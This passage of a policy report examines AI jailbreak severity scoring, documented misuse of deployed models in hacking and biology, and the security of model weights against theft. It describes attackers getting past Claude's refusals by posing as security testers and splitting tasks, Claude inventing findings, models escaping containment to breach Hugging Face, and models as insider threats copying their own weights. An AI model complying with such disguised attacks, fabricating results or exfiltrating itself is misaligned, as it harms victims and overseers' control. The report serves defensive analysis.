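The three groups are too coarse for a company or a government to judge how urgently to respond. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software could be worse than a broad one that helps with dozens of trivial tasks. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale applies only to hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

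The draft scores a jailbreak on four measures. One of them, capability gain, is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score goes down if the model produces many false leads and an expert has to pick out the real ones.

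Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking. A jailbreak that produced expert-level attacks but needed days of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

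Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get the technique. An already public method gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

With $g$ for capability gain, $b$ for breadth, $w$ for ease of weaponisation and $d$ for discoverability, the first calculation is

$$\text{CJS level} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ L(g + b + w + d) & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

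where $L$ converts the total into one of the five levels. The special rule for $g = 0$ is necessary because a plain sum would still give points to a jailbreak that is broad, easy and public but adds nothing to what attackers can already do. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. They might do so if one particular answer was very dangerous, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak could be combined with other known weaknesses.

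Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary defences in place for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have given attackers something no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

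### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The public facts about the Amazon technique are enough for a rough score.

| Measure | Relevant facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique revealed several vulnerabilities, with exploit code for one | Above 0, probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user would still have had to do most of the work of an attack | Probably low |
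| Discoverability | Specialists at a partner company found it | Low, if the method stayed confidential |

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the bypass is CJS-0. None of the grounds for raising the level clearly applies, since Anthropic had a fix within weeks and says the answers were routine defensive work. A sceptical reviewer might give one point for capability gain because Fable 5 may have found the flaws more reliably than weaker models. The other scores would then count, but the total would probably still be near the bottom of the scale. A finding at that level would not seem to justify shutting down a model for every user.

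If the technique also worked on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find, capability gain could reach its maximum, and breadth would probably rise too. The rating could therefore be anywhere from the bottom of the scale to near the top, depending on how well the technique works on these harder vulnerabilities. Testing it on them would settle most of the disagreement between Anthropic and the government.

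The example also shows some problems with the scale. Measuring capability gain against other models makes sense for deciding how much harm one jailbreak adds. But if ten companies' models can all be jailbroken to do the same dangerous thing, each company can score its own jailbreak at zero by pointing to the other nine. The draft is also unclear about whether the comparison includes what other models do only when jailbroken. If it does, the companies with the weakest guardrails will lower the severity scores of other companies' jailbreaks.

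Scoring jailbreaks on discoverability gives researchers an awkward incentive to publish them, because a published jailbreak scores higher than a privately reported one and may get a faster response. A discoverability score of zero also overstates the protection that confidentiality gives, because an attacker may have found the same technique independently.

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to score them leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies dispute the severity of even well-connected testers' findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A shared scale would make disputes over severity easier to follow, since a company would have to say which of the four scores it disagreed with. But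 the developer would still have a reason to be lenient, and outsiders will find capability gain, the most important score, the hardest to check. They would need access to the model without its guardrails to know what a jailbreak might have unlocked.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists three criteria: capability gain, scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three measures in Anthropic's draft, but the list doesn't include the fourth, discoverability.

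One advantage of leaving discoverability out of the main score is that a jailbreak's rating would stay the same when someone posts the method online, so researchers couldn't raise it by publishing. But a company deciding what to fix first needs to know whether attackers already have the method, so it would have to track that separately.

Ferreira compares the Forum's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS separates a flaw's basic severity from facts that change over time, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in the history of CVSS and in two later systems, EPSS and SSVC, that deal with questions CVSS leaves open. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the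 next 30 days, and SSVC takes an organisation through a series of decisions about how soon to act.

Jailbreaks are harder to rate than software flaws in one respect. A flaw in a particular version of a program stays the same until someone patches it, and anyone with a copy can usually check that it exists. But a closed model's developer can change its guardrails overnight, and the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. A jailbreak's rating therefore means little without a date and a success rate.

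With one of the later systems for scoring severity, officials would have known in June how bad the Amazon finding was, but they would still have needed a rule for how to respond. They could have given Anthropic a deadline for a repair, limited the model's hacking features or restricted new accounts. Any of these would have disrupted far fewer people than a general shutdown. Anthropic has said how it will respond to the most severe jailbreaks, and it wants a durable and transparent process for government involvement in AI releases, backed by regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

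## Known cases of misuse through deployed models

Unlike the Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's guardrails, some people have used closed models to break into real networks, run scams and spread propaganda. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from AI companies' threat reports, which describe users the companies have caught and banned.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign

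In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

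The attackers built a system that gave Claude a target and let it work largely alone. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a weakness and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates from the pattern and speed of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At their peak, the requests came several times a second.

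The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Honest security testers send very similar requests, and Claude couldn't check who was asking. A check on any single exchange would have found little evidence of the attack.

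Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring across many exchanges caught what the earlier layers had missed, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work and doesn't measure how much the attackers needed it. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which skilled people could have run themselves, though more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

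Many security specialists thought the report offered too little evidence. Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise (traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers) so that others can search their own records for them, but Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that this left other organisations unable to tell whether the same group had attacked them. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

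The lack of indicators was a serious fault because outsiders could not check Anthropic's account without them. But the account is plausible. Murray noted that many steps in a break-in resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day, and a company writing an advertisement would be unlikely to stress that its product made up results. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), includes indicators for several cases. One case involves a Russian espionage group whose attacks through hotel wifi used a method that Microsoft had described two months earlier.

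### The Mexican government breach

Starting in December 2025, an unknown hacker used Claude for about a month to break into Mexican government networks. According to Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up cited in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records and government employees' login details. Paganini (2026) reports in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* that the victims were ten agencies and a financial institution, and that the hacker sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts.

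The hacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Claude flagged the instructions to hide evidence as suspicious and replied that honest testers document what they do. After the hacker changed approach, Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused occasionally.

Account monitoring also seems to have failed. As far as the public record shows, an outside company, Gambit, caught the attack after the hacker already had the data. Gambit found the hacker's conversations with Claude in publicly available material while looking for signs of recent attacks. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

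The extent of the harm is disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit also had a reason to seek attention, since it announced $61 million in funding on the same day. But Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude, so the evidence that the guardrails failed is stronger than the evidence about who was breached.

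### Stolen keys and short-lived bans

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, and student applications, some from minors. The activist also built a dark web site where people could look up supporters of the targeted political movement by name.

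The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify paying customers. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners, so checks on who had opened the accounts helped little. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign but doesn't explain how it detected the activist.

Classifiers did better in some of Anthropic's biology cases. In May 2026 one blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. In the proposed research, a military institute would alter how the virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the content.

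Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform was also set up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research, and the write-ups described the changes to the virus as losses of function. The classifier worked against the original request, but the regional restrictions and the bans failed. Anthropic reports no resulting harm and doesn't claim that the scientists intended any.

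In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models and have lighter safeguards. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these, and estimates that most of the help was clerical. If Anthropic is right, the guardrails reduced the quality of the help even though the researcher kept getting answers, a benefit that a count of successful bypasses would not show.

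Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, work that could lead to either painkillers or weapons. The biology classifier let most of it through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve.

### The cases that nobody reports

Companies can only report misuse that somebody has noticed. Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. An attacker who sends thousands of requests or leaves conversations where others can find them is much more likely to appear in a report than one who sends a few well-disguised questions. Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says those in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable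 and novel it has found.

The number of bans is therefore a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. If it caught 90% of the accounts that deserved a ban, it missed about 92, but if it caught only 10%, it missed about 7,500. An increase in bans could reflect more misuse or better detection. One attacker may also hold many accounts.

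Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models and points to their stronger safeguards. These may well have helped, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months that the September report covers, and Mythos was open only to selected organisations. Many attackers also managed with weaker models, so they had less reason to try to get past the stricter guardrails. And some misuse of Fable may have gone unnoticed.

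### Whether the model made a difference

A user may go ahead with a harmful project even after a model refuses to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online that didn't seem to come from its models.

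Hardly anyone saw those posts. By late November, none of the campaign's videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views. The refusal doesn't explain that failure, because a better plan from ChatGPT wouldn't have given the campaign an audience. OpenAI's other cases suggest that the popularity of the accounts that post matters more than whether AI wrote the posts.

The opposite mistake is to blame a jailbroken model for everything the attacker went on to do. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the additional harm that AI makes possible:

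$$\text{uplift} = H_{\text{with AI}} - H_{\text{without AI}}$$

Here $H$ is the harm an attacker does. Suppose a group uses Claude to break into ten networks. If it could have broken into eight of them without AI, the uplift is two networks, and if it could have broken into none, the uplift is ten. Investigators can observe how many networks the group broke into, but they have to estimate how many it could have broken into without AI.

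Anthropic's hacking cases help somewhat with that estimate. None depended on an entirely new kind of attack, so skilled people could probably have carried out many of the individual steps. The scale is harder to explain without AI. After breaching one software supplier, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work of the extraction. There is stronger evidence that the models saved attackers a great deal of labour than that they let attackers do things experts could not.

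It is also hard to tell which model is responsible for an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models. In the Mexican case, Gambit says the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, for example to ask how to move through a network. OpenAI says its models refused. Each company sees only the conversations with its own models, so neither can easily reconstruct the whole attack.

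Sometimes nobody knows which model the attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals with code to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google is highly confident that they used AI to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The criminals planned to use the code on a large scale, but Google helped the tool's maker respond and may have prevented the attacks. The model could have been a jailbroken closed one or an open-weight one with its refusals removed, so the case isn't evidence for or against any company's guardrails.

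### What a useful record would contain

Measuring how well guardrails work would require a record of failed attempts at misuse as well as successful ones. For each attempt, the record would need to include the model, the version of its guardrails, the number of tries, the guardrail layer that reacted first, the time before the company closed the account, and whether the same person came back. Without the timing, readers couldn't distinguish a ban after the first prompt from a ban after a month of theft.

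Public records contain much less than this. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the models involved, the dates and the amount of data stolen. These details help trace what happened, but a collection of such entries can't show how many similar attempts the guardrails stopped.

The record would also need independent evidence of harm from victims, banks or police. OpenAI banned a network, probably based in Cambodia, that ran a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those messages are OpenAI's main evidence, and the company couldn't verify the figures.

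Cases that outsiders discover could help estimate how many the company misses:

$$\text{share detected} \approx \frac{\text{outsiders' cases that the company had already caught}}{\text{all cases that outsiders found}}$$

If outsiders found 40 cases and the company had already caught 30 of them, its estimated detection rate would be about 75%. The true rate is probably lower, because careless attackers are easier for both the company and outsiders to find. The Mexican breach would apparently count as a miss, as would a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic first identified after a tip from an outside research group.

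Planted attacks would give a more reliable figure. Authorised testers could pose as criminals on ordinary accounts without warning the company's monitoring staff. Since the testers would know how many attacks they had made, they could calculate what share the company caught and how long detection took. They would still have to guess how real attackers behave.

Estimating the effect of new guardrails on actual harm would require companies to compare their records, since blocked attackers may switch models, as the chikungunya platform did automatically. If misuse fell at one company and rose by the same amount at its competitors, the guardrails would not have reduced total misuse.

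## Stealing the weights

In the misuse cases above, the company could at least close an account once it noticed the problem, but someone who has copied a model's weights can use the model without an account.

### What a thief gets

The developer's classifiers and account checks don't apply to a stolen copy, and a little fine-tuning removes its refusals. The thief also gets abilities that the developer withholds from the public. Fable 5's weights, for example, would probably give a thief the hacking ability that Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5's vetted users. Of the protections covered so far, only keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights would still work on a stolen copy.

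Theft also saves the cost of training. The most detailed public study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a research institute that works on US national security. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, $78 million would pay for about 16 trillion tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

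A stolen model becomes outdated because the thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements. Theft therefore does the most damage when the stolen model is far ahead of anything people can download.

### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

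| Kind of route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 |
| Compromising existing login details | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery | 5 |

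Only 15 of the routes belong to the first four groups, which cover conventional digital security. A company with an excellent network security team could still lose its weights to a bribed employee or a compromised supplier. Suppose an attacker had an independent 5% chance of getting in through each of the nine groups. The chance that at least one would work is

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$$

If the company closed off one group completely, the chance would fall only to 34%. This is a simplification, because real thefts usually combine several routes, but it shows why RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. A thief can look for the weakest of many routes, unlike someone sending a harmful request to a deployed model, who has to get past every layer of guardrails.

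### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and defines a security level for each. A developer at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers in the third class and below. RAND also lists the measures it thinks each level requires, and each level builds on the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
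|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who don't pick their targets | Regular software updates, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
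| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND also scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores roughly average the experts' opinions of how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore those eight, but doing so would leave it exposed to governments.

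The scores for weaker attackers are more reliable, because the experts largely agreed about them. They disagreed much more about states, and about attacks that use physical access, suppliers or people. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, partly because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The experts disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. Some also wanted at most a few dozen employees to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. They agreed much more widely that insiders are a serious risk, and SL2 doesn't cover them.

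### Where the developers stand

Developers rarely say which level they have reached. In a talk on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on reaching SL5, estimated that most frontier labs were around the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind.

A year and a half later, security at the two leading American companies seems to be at roughly the same level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes,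 2026) adds that the reviews identified a potential for catastrophic misuse. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies simply as below SL3.

Whether a company is at SL3 or just below it matters because SL3 is the first level meant to stop a company's own employees. A company just below SL3 might keep out most professional hackers but still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer. Neither reading suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic could reliably stop a skilled government team.

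The companies may have improved their security even though the ratings are similar. One rating is an individual's impression of many labs, and the other comes from an anonymous account of reviews of two labs. The levels also depend on what attackers can do, so a company has to keep improving its defences just to stay at the same level.

Companies' public commitments haven't gone much further. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, criticised two of the 2025 policies. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blames competition, since a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and adds that the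 company would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's *responsible scaling policy v3* says that some of the strongest protections, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still keeps the industry-wide recommendations separate from the company's own roadmap. An earlier version of that roadmap aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements.

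In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. The criticism is fair, but the company's argument also has some merit, because a thief who can't get one company's weights may steal a similar model from another. That argument is weakest for a company whose model is clearly ahead, because no rival has an equally valuable model to steal.

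AI companies have started hiring people who know how states operate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes this recruitment, including OpenAI's reported hires from the CIA. RAND's list for SL4 includes this kind of experience, but it also includes changes to hardware and data centres, which take much longer than hiring.

### What the top level would require

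In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart's task force has since drafted requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, and who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

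The draft puts the developer's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights are kept in more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each within a single facility. Only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so researchers can't write a program and try it on the spot. The rooms must be shielded against electromagnetic leaks and may not contain wireless devices. At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times.

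The draft doesn't estimate what all this would cost. Nevo, who proposes that the government own full-scale SL5 facilities, estimates that they would cost tens of billions of dollars. That is at least ten times the budget assumed for the attacker, though some of the money would pay for computing capacity that a developer needs anyway.

For a company that sells access to its models, the isolation could cost more than the buildings. The public can't reach any part of an SL5 network, so a model inside it couldn't answer customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, which might earn more from that research than from customers. Such a lab could keep its strongest model in the enclave and sell a weaker one, but SL5 as drafted would not protect the weights of a widely sold model. RAND recommended more research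 on how to combine SL5 with serving the public, and Thiergart listed this as an open problem in her 2025 talk.

Some of the requirements also need technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, AI chips should protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of that protection depends on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers' security claims for commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. In her talk, Thiergart warned that US security clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

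The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to design, so a company that waits for evidence of a serious threat to start designing them will probably be too late.

### Limiting how much data can leave

One measure at the higher levels is egress limiting, which caps how much data can leave a data centre. This makes the weights harder to steal because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network, whatever method they used.

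The time needed to send a complete copy is

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{r}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bytes that store each one, and $r$ is the rate at which data can leave. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, a fairly ordinary connection, a thief could send all of it in about 4.4 hours, or less than a night. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days.

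But a daily cap of 10 gigabytes would be too low for a popular service. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens and each token takes about four bytes, 10 gigabytes covers 2.5 million answers a day. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would need 400 gigabytes, and at that rate a thief could take the full 2 terabytes of weights in five days.

| Daily cap | Answers a day within the cap | Time to send 2 terabytes |
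|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 2.5 million | 200 days |
| 40 gigabytes | 10 million | 50 days |
| 400 gigabytes | 100 million | 5 days |

These figures help explain a disagreement among RAND's experts. Some thought output limits would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, because a model that only a few thousand employees use can have a much lower cap than one with hundreds of millions of users.

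The developer can improve the trade-off by compressing the answers. If text shrank to a tenth of its size, the service with 100 million answers a day would fit within 40 gigabytes, and a theft would take 50 days instead of five. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going further by having the strongest model send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside, and having the weaker model write the full text for the user. It also notes that weights are generally harder to compress than text.

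Thieves can compress the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a smaller copy is easier to steal. If the hypothetical model shrank to a quarter of its size, stealing it would take 50 days instead of 200, and the developer would have to lower the cap to 2.5 gigabytes a day to restore the original time. A cautious developer would therefore base the cap on the smallest copy still useful to a thief. The paper also discusses making weights harder to compress and limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre.

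The calculation also assumes that the thief gets the whole allowance. If customers' answers use 9 of the 10 gigabytes, only 1 gigabyte a day is left, and the theft would take about five and a half years. A thief might try to disguise stolen data as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this by checking the model's outputs. It also recommends that every message leaving the server match a request that came in. According to the same paper, Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

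A cap on outgoing data gives the developer time to stop a theft, which helps only if someone notices it. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Against such a group, a 200-day delay with poor monitoring might achieve nothing. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap built into hardware so that it holds even if monitoring fails, but they haven't settled on specific limits. They also note that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

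A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, and it doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers still sometimes had weights on their own machines. An intruder who can't take the model away may still be able to use it where it is. A cap also does little against people who copy a model's abilities from its ordinary answers, since the company means to send those. It doesn't protect research ideas either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

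### Leaks and break-ins so far

The best-known leak of weights happened in March 2023, when a copy of Meta's new Llama model became available for anyone to download within about a week of Meta starting to give it to approved researchers. RAND counts this as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and says there was arguably a second case. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. He blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

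Both leaks began with copies the developer had given to outsiders, so they provide little evidence of how well a company can protect weights on its own servers. But they support RAND's advice to keep all copies in a small number of closely monitored systems.

Later incidents at major developers involved other secrets. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design in a case from the year before her talk. The engineer did not have to break in, which is why the experts worry so much about insiders. In September 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were doing security testing and did not take any weights, but they reached the code even though OpenAI had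 every reason to guard against such an attack. Private code is valuable in itself and could help an attacker plan the next step.

AI models can now do much of an attacker's work, which was not true when RAND collected its feasibility scores. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the break-in prompted calls for regulation and for different ways of testing frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute had also tested one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its hardest network exercise, but that exercise used an artificial network rather than a real company's defended systems.

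The break-in is good evidence that some attacks no longer need a large team of experts. If a criminal group can get a model to do the work of a skilled team, it may gain access to attack routes that RAND's experts thought only states could use. A company that met SL3 by the standards of 2024 may then no longer stop every attacker in the third class.

The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence about how easily someone could steal a closed model. Hugging Face exists to share models, so it can't isolate its systems as strictly as a developer can isolate its weights. Physical and human routes of attack still require people on site. Defenders also have the same kind of tools as attackers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported that a Chinese open-weight model helped contain the attack.

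The incident also supports a warning in the SL5 draft that a model may become an insider threat. A developer's models run on the machines that hold their weights, so a model that tried to copy itself out would start much closer to the weights than any outside hacker. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against hackers, including caps on outgoing data, to work against models too, but their first draft has no measures specifically for models that act as insiders.

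### No confirmed theft from a closed lab

As of early December 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is more reassuring about theft by criminals or activists than about theft by governments. A criminal might try to sell the model, and an activist might publish it. Either would probably attract attention, as the Llama leak did. A government would have good reason to use the model secretly on its own computers. The victim might not know about the theft, or might prefer not to announce it.

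A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a thief of a given kind has stolen a model. Let $q$ be the chance that such a theft would have stayed out of public view. After seeing no public sign of a theft, the person should revise the estimate to

$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8}$$

If thefts by criminals and activists stay hidden only 10% of the time, the lack of news lowers the estimated chance that one has happened from 20% to about 2%. If thefts by states stay hidden 90% of the time, it lowers the estimate only to about 18%. The 20% is invented, but for any similar starting figure, the lack of news is good evidence against a theft that would probably become public and almost no evidence against one that would probably stay hidden.

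Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes a September warning from three US agencies that Chinese AI companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones. A company that already had the American models' weights would have much less need to do this, which suggests that these companies don't have them, at least not for the newest models. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have a copy that it hasn't shared.

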